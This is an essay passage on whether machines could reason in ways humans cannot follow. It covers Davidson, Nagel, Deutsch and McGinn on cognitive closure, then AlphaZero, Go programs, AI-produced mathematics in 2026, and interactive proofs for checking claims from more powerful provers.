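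Conant's argument is strongest when applied to beings who share no logic with us. Intuitionists reject a classical law, but we can understand what they deny because we agree with them about much else. The argument therefore doesn't show that every disagreement about logic is empty. Philosophers such as Sullivan (2020, in *Varieties of Alien Thought*) also dispute Conant's interpretation of Frege.

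Wittgenstein later imagined less extreme cases, including people who sell wood by the area a pile covers, whatever its height. If someone spreads a pile out, these people say there is now more wood and charge more for it. This seems to show that people could measure and calculate by quite different rules.

Barry Stroud argued in "Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity" (1965) that such examples seem intelligible only because they leave out the rest of these people's lives. A buyer might lift the biggest bundle he can carry, drop it so that the logs scatter, and find that he has just lifted more wood than he can lift. The more questions we ask about these people, such as whether they think the logs grew or what they think about weight, the less we understand them. Stroud concluded that it is a contingent fact that we find our ways of reasoning natural, since people might have developed differently.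 But this doesn't give us alternatives that we understand and could choose from.

### Can we find a mind without finding it rational?

The philosopher Donald Davidson reached a similar conclusion by considering translation. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (Davidson, 1974), he asks what would show that a speaker has concepts completely different from ours. He assumes that two speakers have different systems of concepts only if at least part of one's language can't be translated into the other's. He thinks we need an argument before concluding that sounds nobody can translate aren't a language.

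Davidson's argument starts from how we interpret other people. Suppose a ketch, a type of two-masted boat, sails past and a friend says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have mistaken the position of the rear mast, which distinguishes a yawl from a ketch. But if he has good eyesight and a clear view, he more likely uses "yawl" for what we call a ketch. To work out what he means, we have to assume that most of his other beliefs are true. With a complete stranger, we know neither what his words mean nor what he believes, so we can begin only by assuming that he is right about most things by our own standards, an assumption known as the principle of charity.

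If the interpretation succeeds, the stranger largely agrees with us. If it fails completely, we have no evidence about what the stranger believes. If it fails only in part, we need not conclude that the stranger has different concepts rather than just different beliefs. Davidson concludes that we "could not be in a position to judge" that others had radically different concepts or beliefs.

Critics object that this confuses what exists with what we can detect. Some planets may be too far away for anyone on Earth ever to observe, but they would still exist. Similarly, there might be minds whose thoughts we could never identify as thoughts.

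Davidson has a partial answer, because he also argues that we have no idea of truth in a language independent of translation. We explain what it is for the German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" to be true by saying that it is true if and only if snow is white, and "snow is white" is its translation. An alien system of concepts would have to be "largely true but not translatable", and Davidson thinks we don't understand "true" well enough to make sense of this. If he is right, the comparison with planets fails, since we do know what an unobserved planet would be.

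Thomas Nagel rejects this answer in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He holds that our idea of reality includes the possibility of things that we could never conceive. Some minds, such as those of young children, can't grasp truths that we can, and we can suppose that other minds could grasp truths that we can't. This seems right, because we can understand the claim that a species has beliefs we could never express, even though we can't give an example of one.

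Davidson's argument has another gap that matters for superior minds. He considers complete and partial failures of translation, but says he will neglect possible asymmetries between the two languages. A mind far better than ours might easily translate everything we say, while we could translate only part of what it says. It could tell us in English that it had thoughts for which English has no words. Its reliability on subjects we can check would be some evidence that it was telling the truth.

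However, Nagel's point is about truths and concepts, and it doesn't follow that there could be a logic that contradicts ours. In *The Last Word* (1997), he argues that we can't treat our simplest logical inferences as mere products of human nature, because any argument that they are would have to rely on them. He can therefore believe that some truths are beyond our reach without believing that any of them conflict with our basic logic.

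### False, empty or undetectable?

The claim that a known rival is better than classical logic has a definite meaning once someone specifies the standard. Priest thinks his own paraconsistent logic is better, and Williamson disagrees. Beall and Restall think no logic is the only correct one. The table gives a harder case from their opponents and critics, a superior logic that people could never recognise as a logic.

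| Philosopher | Status of an unrecognisable superior logic |
|---|---|
| Descartes | Possible for God to create, but beyond our understanding |
| Frege | False: beings who rejected the laws of logic would be mad, not superior |
| Stroud | Empty in practice: the alternative stops making sense when we fill in the details |
| Conant | Empty: neither the claim nor its denial has a meaning |
| Davidson | Undetectable, and empty too if truth depends on translation |
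| Nagel | Undetectable truths are possible, but a logic that contradicts our simplest inferences is not |

If a machine printed pages of unreadable marks and then stated a theorem, we could have evidence that the marks were part of its reasoning, contrary to what Davidson's argument might suggest. Engineers could scramble some of the marks and see whether the machine then made mistakes. If its theorems always passed our checks, we would have good reason to trust it, even if we never learned to read the marks.

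But this success wouldn't show that the machine's logic conflicts with ours. If a theorem follows from our axioms in first-order logic, Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees that it has an ordinary proof, though the machine might have found it by better methods. If the theorem doesn't follow from our axioms, the machine might be using a stronger principle that we could add to them.

Suppose instead that the machine announced that some statement and its denial were both true, and still built excellent bridges. We would have to decide whether it had discovered a true contradiction or we had misunderstood its word for "not". One strange sentence would be weak evidence for the contradiction, just as one remark about a yawl is weak evidence that a friend can't see. If the machine could show that accepting the contradiction led to better predictions than any consistent theory, Priest would have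 a much stronger case. But the machine would have to show this by reasoning that we could follow, and its logic would then be one we could recognise.

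## Are there things that human minds could never understand?

A machine could share our logic completely and still understand things that no person ever could. Nagel held that some truths may be beyond human minds, and other philosophers believe this about particular problems, such as how the brain produces consciousness. They call it cognitive closure when a mind's make-up prevents it from ever grasping some truth or concept. David Deutsch, one of the founders of quantum computing, thinks nothing is closed to people in this way. If he is right, a machine might find explanations long before we did, but we could learn any of them.

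### Deutsch's universal explainers

In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch describes people as universal explainers, able to create and understand any explanation that can be found. He was replying to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch gives one argument about hardware and another about software, and he repeated both in a 2022 interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *David Deutsch*.

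The hardware argument builds on the pencil-and-paper argument. If people can carry out any program by hand, and no known device can compute anything that a program can't, then our brains can differ from other thinking hardware only in speed and memory. Technology can extend both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use the same technology to speed up their own thinking.

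Deutsch applies this to special-purpose parts of the brain too. Suppose some people are born without a part that others need for mathematical insight. That part affects the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals. A device that calculated which signals to send and which chemicals to adjust could do the same job, and anyone fitted with it would gain the insight.

Someone who accepts everything so far might still say that our minds' software could never form certain concepts, however much hardware we added. In his book Deutsch replies that this amounts to saying the world can't be explained, which is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural". If we believe in a realm that only superhuman beings can explain, he says, we need never have given up the myth of Persephone, in which winter comes because a goddess has to spend part of each year in the underworld.

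Deutsch still holds this view. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast from September 2025, he says that a brain, a chess program and a language model all have the same computing power in principle and differ only in their programs. To him, a very fast artificial mind would be only a mind with a fast computer, and people can have fast computers too. In another podcast, *David Deutsch on AGI, Alignment and Existential Risk* (February 2026), he discusses his position that such minds would be no more dangerous than people.

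### Calculating without understanding

The hardware argument shows at most that people can carry out any calculation, which doesn't mean they would understand it. For example, someone can work through a chess program by hand without knowing how to play chess.

People also understand some things that they can't calculate. No program can solve the halting problem, for example, but the proof of this fits into a paragraph. Deutsch told Patel that if a law of physics contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still write it as *f*(*x*) and study its properties, even though they couldn't predict its values. He concludes, reasonably, that limits on computing needn't be limits on understanding. But if computing and understanding are that different, being able to compute everything computable doesn't guarantee being able to understand everything that has an explanation.

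Brains are also finite, whereas a universal Turing machine has an endless tape. In Joseph Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Deutsch says that his computer behaves exactly like a universal machine because the tasks he gives it don't reach the limits of its memory. But a brain trying to understand the hardest explanation might run out of memory. Pencil and paper give it more storage, but the research on experts suggested that they don't let it consider more things together. A device wired into the brain might do that, and Deutsch could fairly say that this is only more hardware.

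Apes are a bigger problem for the hardware argument. Deutsch told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone made intricate changes to its neurons. The ape has much less memory, but people rarely use all of theirs at once. Someone having a conversation, for example, isn't using what they know about driving or playing the piano. If Deutsch is right, an ape's hardware is as universal as ours, yet no ape understands quantum theory, so universal hardware guarantees very little understanding.

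The device for mathematical insight has a similar weakness, because somebody would have to write its program. If we count rewriting a brain's program as extending its abilities, then apes can understand quantum theory too. Deutsch needs a claim about software that is true of people but not of apes, namely that we can reach any explanation by learning, without anyone else rewiring our brains.

### Why would the human program have no limits?

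Deutsch compares human thought to other systems that became universal in a single jump. A number system with a different sign for each number soon runs out of signs, but ten digits whose value depends on their position can represent any whole number. Deutsch thinks the ability to explain is similar, and that a mind either has all of it or none.

But a system is universal only for a particular class of things. With ten digits we can write every whole number, but we need another symbol to write one half, and no finite string of digits exactly equals √2. Turing precisely defined the class for which computers are universal, so he could prove that one machine can imitate all the others. Nobody has defined "explanation" precisely enough for a similar proof. An explainer also has to come up with the explanation, while a universal computer only has to run the programs it receives.

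Deutsch admitted to Sana that nobody understands, even in principle, what kind of program makes a mind generally intelligent, though he expects that someone will. Until then, it is hard to see how anyone could know that this program has no limits.

According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, Deutsch thinks we know that people have general intelligence from their stories, including how they choose what to work on. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked him about a future GPT-8 that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem and how it had solved it, Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. But solving one great problem wouldn't show that a mind, human or artificial, could solve every other.

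### Can everyone learn quantum computing?

If all people are universal explainers, they should all be able to understand whatever any person understands. Patel doubted this. He said 21 to 24 per cent of Americans scored at the lowest level in an adult literacy survey, which meant they couldn't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip. He asked whether these people could explain quantum computing.

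Deutsch said people could understand anything, unless they had serious brain damage. They would have to learn a great deal first, perhaps including a whole new way of thinking, and they might not want to. He has a colleague who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. But some of his relatives were forced to migrate and quickly learned languages they had never wanted to speak.

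Patel replied that the IQ scores of identical twins raised in different families correlate at about 0.8, roughly as closely as one person's scores on different days. This suggests that genes matter a great deal. Deutsch answered that the twins might share some other trait, perhaps in their appearance, that leads adults to treat them alike without realising it. This is possible, but he couldn't name the trait.

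He has a better defence in a point the psychologist Steven Pinker made to him on Walker's podcast. Heritability measures how far differences among people in a group go together with differences in their genes. It is almost always well above zero for psychological traits, but it doesn't measure what any one person could learn. Even if genes explained most differences in IQ, everyone might still be able to learn quantum computing, some in a year and others in two hundred years. The literacy survey, too, measures only what people can do now.

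These differences neither refute nor support Deutsch's view. Nobody lives for two hundred years, and the belief that everyone would eventually understand goes far beyond anything we have seen people do.

### Is "beyond us" the same as "supernatural"?

Deutsch's software argument is circular as a reply to Rees. It moves from "people can't explain it" to "it has no explanation". But quantum theory is beyond chimpanzees without being supernatural, and something beyond us could be just as natural. Deutsch can rule this out only by assuming that people are universal explainers, which is what he set out to show.

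Deutsch's argument works better as advice. He told Patel that a theory that says something is impossible has to explain why. Logicians have explained why a given system can't settle certain mathematical statements. But someone who just says that consciousness is too hard for us could say the same about any unsolved problem, and people have often said it about problems that others later solved. So it would be a mistake to give up on a particular problem only because no one has solved it yet. Rees can accept this advice, because he says that there may be things we can't understand but doesn't tell physicists to give up on any particular problem.

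Deutsch also concedes that no experiment could refute his own theory that all interesting problems can be solved. Whenever people failed to solve one, he could say they hadn't found the answer yet.

### The case for cognitive closure

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which we haven't solved but could, from mysteries, which human minds could never solve. He expects there to be mysteries because of our biology. The genes that enable an embryo to grow arms also prevent it from growing wings, and he thinks whatever makes us good at some kinds of thinking probably rules out others. A rat, for example, can learn many mazes, but not one in which it has to turn right at every prime-numbered junction.

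The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that any mind with a definite structure can form some concepts and not others. A mind with no structure would have no reason to prefer one idea to another, so it couldn't learn anything. For example, a forecaster who treats every sequence of weather as equally likely can't use past weather to predict tomorrow's.

Neither of them shows that anything true and important is beyond our understanding. A mind with a definite structure might still be able to form every concept that science needs, just as a computer with a definite structure can run any program that fits in its memory.

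Colin McGinn went further and named specific mysteries, which Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, list as consciousness, the self, meaning, free will and knowledge. McGinn asks how millions of brain cells, none of which feels anything, can together produce the experience of seeing red. He believes that a natural, scientific answer exists but that we are "cut off by our very cognitive constitution" from finding it, much as a dog can't find out about electrons.

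One of McGinn's arguments is that these problems bewilder us in a way that ordinary scientific problems don't. His other argument is that we can explain things only by breaking them into simple elements and finding the laws by which the elements combine, as when a chemist explains water by its molecules. McGinn thinks that consciousness isn't made of parts of the brain in this way, so this method will never work on it.

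Nagel's best-known example of closure, in *The View from Nowhere*, starts with people who never pass the mental age of nine and so can't understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. He imagines a world in which everyone is like this. They have a language and know a good deal, but there is much they can never know, and nobody around to tell them so. If one of their philosophers argued, as Davidson did about us, that they could make no sense of truths beyond their own concepts, that philosopher would be wrong. Nagel thinks we are probably in the same position.

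Deutsch would presumably say that these people have damaged hardware and could understand the equations once it was repaired. But everyone in Nagel's world would regard their brains as normal, as we do ours.

### Using a theory that nobody can picture

Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn confuses two kinds of understanding: having an accurate theory of something, and feeling that the theory makes sense. Astronomers who believed that the sun went round the earth had a theory that made sense to them but was wrong. People can also have an accurate theory that doesn't make sense to them. Physicists use quantum mechanics to describe particles very accurately, even though the idea that a particle can be in two places at once may never make intuitive sense to anyone. Similarly, mathematicians calculate with infinity without being able to imagine infinite space.

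Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's bewilderment shows only that we may never have the feeling of understanding. To support his claim that we can never have the theory, they say, he would have to consider what science might discover, which he hardly does. They add that bewilderment can fade, since most people once found it absurd that the earth moves or that tiny organisms can kill a person.

This answers the argument from bewilderment well, but it doesn't address McGinn's other argument. If people can form only theories that combine simple elements by laws, and the true theory of consciousness isn't of that kind, we could never write it down, whatever we felt about it. Vlerick and Boudry mention this argument only in a footnote. A defender of science could reply that physicists have changed what counts as an explanation before. Newton's contemporaries objected that gravity seemed to act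 across empty space without anything to transmit it.

It is also unclear whether an accurate theory that makes no sense to anyone would satisfy people who want to understand something. The physicist Mario Krenn doesn't think it would. 72news.ru's *Физик описал антиутопию будущего науки из-за ИИ* (2026), a Russian report on a book excerpt published by MIT Technology Review, quotes him as expecting computers to produce physics solutions that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this unacceptable because the whole aim of physics is to understand things from first principles.

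Boudry and Vlerick, with the physicist Taner Edis, have since argued in *The End of Science?* (2020) that it is a mistake to examine the brain on its own, because people get past its limits with instruments, mathematics, metaphors and collaboration. A camera can turn ultraviolet light into a visible image, and hundreds of physicists can each check one part of an experiment too large for any one person to check. People can combine these aids in endless ways, so anyone who calls something a mystery ought to show that no combination would help. Vlerick had made a related argument in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure* (2014).

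That is a demanding standard of proof, and McGinn doesn't meet it. But there may still be a limit that nobody has proved. Vlerick and Boudry say they have only answered McGinn's argument, not shown that human minds can understand everything.

### What separates apes from people

Rees's comparison with chimpanzees shows that cognitive closure exists in some animals. How far the comparison applies to humans depends on how our minds differ from theirs.

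In *Darwin's Mistake* (2008), Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argued against Darwin's view that human and animal minds differ only in degree. They think animals learn a great deal about what they perceive, but that only people reason about abstract relations and the roles things play in them. For example, pigeons and baboons can learn to sort pictures of 16 symbols into "all the same" and "all different", but they do much worse when there are only a few symbols. If they understood sameness, two symbols should be as easy as 16, so they probably respond to how varied the picture looks.

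Later experiments have made the gap look less sharp. In 2015 Anna Smirnova and colleagues reported on two hooded crows that had learned only to match identical items. When the crows saw a pair of equal shapes, they then chose another equal pair, and when they saw an unequal pair, they chose another unequal one. This looks like matching one relation with another, although the crows might still have been comparing how varied each pair looked. In 2016 Christopher Krupenye and colleagues found that before an actor in a film reached for an object, apes watching the film looked towards the place where he wrongly believed it was.

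Deutsch described a different gap to Sana, saying that apes can copy movements but not actions with a complex purpose, and that human creativity evolved because it helped people work out what others were trying to do. A 2024 study by Edwin van Leeuwen and colleagues complicates this a little. They gave 66 chimpanzees a box that released peanuts if the animals held open a drawer, put a ball in it and closed it again. None solved it in three months. After the researchers trained one chimpanzee in each of two groups, 14 others learned how to do it. So chimpanzees could learn a method with several steps that none of them had invented, though they needed a teacher.

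These experiments leave an enormous gap between animals and humans, since no crow or ape has ever explained anything. But they make it less likely that the abilities behind explanation come all at once. Patel gave the example of a cat that climbs onto a worktop and jumps on a door handle to open the door, without having seen anyone do it. He suggested that the cat has limited creativity, in which case ours could be limited too. Deutsch replied that the cat is using a sophisticated inherited program for moving through undergrowth, and that a dog stuck in a bush can't think of making things temporarily worse to get out. He may be right about cats, but he would have to give a similar explanation for every partial ability that researchers find.

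### Could there be a second jump?

If our ancestors' minds did make a jump in kind, Rees's comparison suggests that it could happen again, and another mind could be to us as we are to apes. But one jump is weak evidence that more are possible, and some jumps can happen only once. The first universal computers could run programs that no earlier calculating machine could. Later computers are faster and have more memory, but none has made a similar jump.

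There is some reason to think the human jump was like this. If Penn and his colleagues are right, people can reason about relations between relations, and nothing obvious stops them from repeating the step. Someone who can think about a debt can think about a market in debts, and then about a law that regulates such markets. We can also ask about things we don't understand, including closure, but there is no sign that chimpanzees wonder about quantum theory.

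But the people in Nagel's example have also made this jump. They have language, ask questions and can think about relations between relations, at least in simple cases. They might well conclude that there were no more jumps to make. A mind would probably find it easy to notice the jumps it has made and very hard to notice one it hasn't. Apes show that minds can have limits of this kind, but not whether ours does.

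### Never, not without help, or not in a lifetime

"Humans can't understand it" can mean that a person couldn't understand something in a lifetime, couldn't understand it without aids, or couldn't understand it under any circumstances.

Some explanations are almost certainly too long for anyone to understand in a lifetime. At 250 words a minute for eight hours every day, a person would read about 2.6 billion words in 60 years. If the shortest explanation of some disease took ten billion words, because thousands of genes affected it in different ways, reading it would take nearly 230 years. Deutsch can accept this, because he thinks that for hundreds of thousands of years, perhaps longer, people were able to create explanations but hardly improved their tools, so being a universal explainer evidently doesn't make anyone quick.

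It is also very plausible that there are things people can't understand without aids. Nobody could have worked out quantum mechanics without writing anything down. Some explanations might need stronger aids than paper, such as a device that let someone consider a hundred interacting causes at once. Chomsky's and McGinn's mysteries are meant to be beyond us even with help, so something wouldn't qualify as one just because its explanation was long or required such a device.

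Nobody has established that there are things human minds could never understand, and it isn't always clear what that claim would mean. With enough changes to its brain, an ape could understand quantum theory, but most people would say its mind was no longer an ape's. Similarly, if we replaced most of someone's brain so that they could follow a machine's explanation, we might be making a new mind instead of extending the old one. A person who changed gradually and could explain each step to their earlier self would be a better example of a human learning something.

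If physicists can't follow a machine's solution, they won't know at first whether understanding it would take ten more years of study, better tools or a different kind of mind. Krenn hopes for tools, perhaps AI systems, that break such solutions into pieces small enough to understand. According to 72news.ru, the computer scientist Been Kim has had some success with a similar approach, teaching chess grandmasters ideas from a machine, but she concedes that scientists may not be satisfied with solving problems by a method they can't explain to their colleagues. The solution would not have been beyond physicists if they understood each piece and could say how the pieces fitted together. If they understood every piece but not why the whole solution worked, they might only need more time, but they would have no obvious way to find out.

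## What do machines that already outperform people show about their reasoning?

A machine whose solutions nobody can follow might have more memory, better concepts, or a kind of reasoning that no person could learn. Machines now beat everyone at chess and Go and have produced proofs about problems that mathematicians had worked on for decades. These cases give some evidence about what gives the machines their advantage and whether people can follow what they do.

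### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

DeepMind's program AlphaZero, introduced in 2017, started with only the rules of chess and became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) asked whether AlphaZero had learned anything that the best human players didn't know but could learn.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for patterns in these numbers that separated the lines of play AlphaZero chose from those it rejected, and treated each pattern as a possible concept. They kept a concept only if another version of the program could learn it from example positions and it fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between people.

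Four top grandmasters then looked for the best move in positions that illustrated these concepts. After studying AlphaZero's solutions, all four did better on new positions of the same kind. The sample is very small, and some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the type of position. But a few examples can't have made the grandmasters think faster or remember more, so the result suggests that AlphaZero's advantage lies partly in better methods, and that people can learn some of them.

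Schut and colleagues conclude that AlphaZero's extra knowledge is not beyond human grasp, but their evidence supports this only for the concepts they tested. They had already discarded the concepts that another program couldn't learn from examples, which are also the ones people are least likely to grasp.

### Better than champions, beaten by an amateur

The evidence from Go covers many more players. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and strong programs soon became available to everyone. In a 2023 study, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analyzed more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how each move affected the player's chance of winning, compared with the program's own choice.

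Professionals made clearly better moves after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more moves that nobody had tried before in the same position, and these tended to be better than earlier novelties. Players surely memorised some of the programs' openings, but memory alone wouldn't explain the good new moves. As in chess, people seem to have learned something from the machines' methods.

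Go programs can also lack knowledge that ordinary players have. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Their attacker won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman strength, although amateurs could easily beat the attacker. It let KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group and then surrounded the ring. KataGo didn't react until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the team, learned the strategy and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program in 2023 without a computer's help.

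Anyone can see that a ring of stones is in danger by counting the empty points next to it. KataGo's developers later trained it on positions of this kind, but in 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues reported that newly trained attackers still beat it, and also beat programs that used two other defences. So a program can beat every champion in normal play and still reason no better than an amateur about some positions.

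### Perfect moves that nobody can explain

Chess endgame tables are a different case because they are never wrong. When only a few pieces are left, a computer can find the result of every possible position by starting from the checkmates and working backwards. A position is won if some move leaves the opponent in a lost position, and lost if every move leaves the opponent in a won position. In 2012, researchers at Moscow State University finished a table for nearly all positions with up to seven pieces. In one of them, the winning side needs 549 moves to force checkmate against the best defence.

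Experts can't explain most of the moves in such a win. The chess writer Tim Krabbé, discussing an earlier table that included a win in 262 moves, said a grandmaster would play these endings no better than someone who had learned chess the day before.

Yet the method behind the table can be described in two sentences, and the table contains no concepts. Its only advantage over a grandmaster is resources. There may be nothing to understand about move 200 except that millions of continuations happen to turn out well. So if people can't make sense of a machine's answer, that alone isn't evidence that the machine reasons in a higher way.

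### A year of mathematical results

Games have fixed rules and a clear winner, whereas a mathematician has to decide what to try and when an argument is good enough. AI systems made rapid progress in mathematics in 2026. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, in May one of its models disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August OpenAI published ten more results, and in September it published a claimed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow.

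On 6 October OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems, and that the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by its ChatGPT Pro service. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

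One day later OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist and Lean expert, looked at thirty manuscripts in his field and found only seven notable. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported in late November that about 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the rest to be right or repairable, but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

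Mathematicians disagree about how new the methods are. The May result used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to the problem before, and within days people used related techniques on other important problems, according to Quanta Magazine. But experts found that two of the August paper's most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them, Scientific American reported.

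Combining known ideas can still be an advance. *The 3-Uniform Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026) refutes a conjecture about how fast an algorithm can find certain patterns in networks. It presents two different proofs found using AI, and remarks that such combinations of ideas had eluded human researchers but may now be easier to find. A machine that has read nearly everything and can try thousands of combinations has more resources than a mathematician, and if it also picks promising combinations, it has better methods too.

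*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), by the research institute Epoch AI, describes a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose problems that were difficult, important and still open in August 2026. Five models had one attempt at each problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none. Since the budgets were equal, this is some evidence that Astra had better methods rather than more computing, though two problems are very few and a dollar buys more computing with some models than with others.

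Epoch AI then gave Astra repeated attempts with larger budgets, and it solved three more problems. Each of those solutions cost more than $300. The same model therefore solved more problems with more resources, but a further 172 attempts at the remaining problems all failed. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had been solved by 29 October, and many of the solutions were in OpenAI's October release.

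### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

The candidate refutations that *From AGI to ASI* lists concern 3-SAT. This is the problem of deciding whether a set of conditions such as "*x* or *y* or not *z*", each with at most three true-or-false variables, can all hold at once. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. Known algorithms are faster than trying them all, but the time they need still grows exponentially. The hypothesis, as *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (2026) states it, is that for some constant *c* above zero, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in about 2^(*cn*) steps.

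OpenAI and Anthropic each announced an AI-generated disproof on 26 October. According to Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial*, OpenAI's model had found its disproof of the exponential time hypothesis ten days earlier, and Lean verified it the next day. Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* adds that the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound than the paper, but one that still refutes the hypothesis.

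Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, are organising an independent review with Ryan Williams, who had long doubted it. In November, *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) already treated the hypothesis as false and examined which weaker one could replace it. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) said only that the two preprints "claim to refute" the original hypothesis.

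If the disproofs are correct, the machines found a better method in the same sense that the Held-Karp method is better than trying every round trip, since its advantage grows with the size of the task. But the advantage appears only on enormous problems. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) calculates when Anthropic's algorithm overtakes the best earlier ones. For one version of the problem, this happened at about 2³³⁸⁵⁸ conditions, and the paper's improvements lower that to about 2⁴²⁰, which is still far more than the roughly 2²⁶⁶ atoms in the observable universe. Researchers may learn a great deal about computation from the new algorithms, but nobody will ever solve a problem faster with them in their present form.

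They also don't give a faster way to plan the salesman's trip. *Monotone Local Search* reports no known way to extend them to several problems whose solutions must be connected, as a round trip must be.

More claims followed in late November, when OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs of a 1979 conjecture that some algebraic expressions are easy to define but can't be calculated efficiently. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that three independently written checkers accepted Anthropic's Lean proof. It also reports that several of the new results share one mathematical framework, based on the geometry of tensors (multi-dimensional tables of numbers). If so, the machines had developed general tools rather than only combining known ideas, and better methods in mathematics are largely tools of this kind.

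Another preprint from OpenAI gives the fastest possible growth rate for the work of multiplying two square tables of numbers. Williams and Or Zamir noticed that it also contained a result on a computer-circuit problem that had seen almost no progress since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced this result, and Zamir said it was unclear whether anyone there had noticed it, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. The result was still unconfirmed in early December. Zamir described the paper as long and hard to follow, but he and Williams evidently understood enough of it to find an important result.

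### Why checking can be easier than finding

People can rely on proofs they could never have found because checking is often much easier than finding. Factorising 8,051 by dividing it by each prime in turn takes 23 divisions, but checking that 8,051 = 83 × 97 takes only one multiplication. In 2020 a team factorised a 250-digit number using computation that would have taken a single processor core about 2,700 years. A laptop can check the result by multiplying the two factors in far less than a second.

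Nobody has proved that factorising has to be slow. None of the results of 2026 settles P versus NP, the open question of whether every problem whose answers are easy to check can also be solved quickly.

Some claims cannot be checked quickly. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* describes a round trip through 24,978 places in Sweden, which Keld Helsgaun found in March 2003. Anyone with the data could confirm its length by adding up the distances, but proving that no shorter trip existed took researchers another fourteen months and the equivalent of about 85 years' work by one computer.

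An interactive proof can sometimes let a checker be sure of a claim like this without repeating the work, by having her ask questions that the prover can't predict. Suppose a colour-blind woman has a red ball and a green ball that look the same to her, and a friend says they differ in colour. She hides them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether she swapped. If the balls were the same colour, he would be right only half the time. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million, so 20 correct answers would give her good reason to believe that the colours differ.

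In 1990 Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan found a way to do this for counting problems, by turning logic into algebra. Suppose a prover claims that "*x* or *y*" is true for three of the four combinations of *x* and *y*. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 when "*x* or *y*" is true and 0 when it is false. The claim is therefore that its four values add up to 3. The checker can test this in three steps:

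1. She asks for the total over both values of *y*, as a formula in *x*. An honest prover answers *x* + 1. She confirms that its values at 0 and 1, which are 1 and 2, add up to 3.
2. She picks a random number for *x*, say 5, where the formula gives 6. She now asks for the original expression at *x* = 5, as a formula in *y*. The prover answers 5 − 4*y*, and its values at 0 and 1 add up to 6, as they should.
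3. She picks a random number for *y*, say 7, where this formula gives −23. She works out *x* + *y* − *xy* for 5 and 7 herself, and gets −23 too.

A prover who claimed that all four combinations work would have to start with a false formula, such as *x* + 1.5. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so at a random *x* the false formula almost certainly gives a wrong value. The prover then has to defend this value with another false formula, which the checker exposes with her own calculation at the end. With 100 variables there are more than 10³⁰ combinations, but the checker needs only about 100 rounds.

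Adi Shamir extended the method in the same year and proved that IP = PSPACE. IP contains the problems for which a checker with limited time and a supply of random numbers can verify the answers of an untrusted, all-powerful prover. PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with limited memory, however long it takes. Both limits are a fixed power of the size of the problem. PSPACE includes many questions about which player can force a win in a game, and these seem to need exponential time. A person with an ordinary computer could thus test some claims they could never work out themselves, when a far more powerful machine makes them. The person would have to state the claim precisely, and the machine would have to do the extra work of answering the person's questions.

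### Checked but not understood

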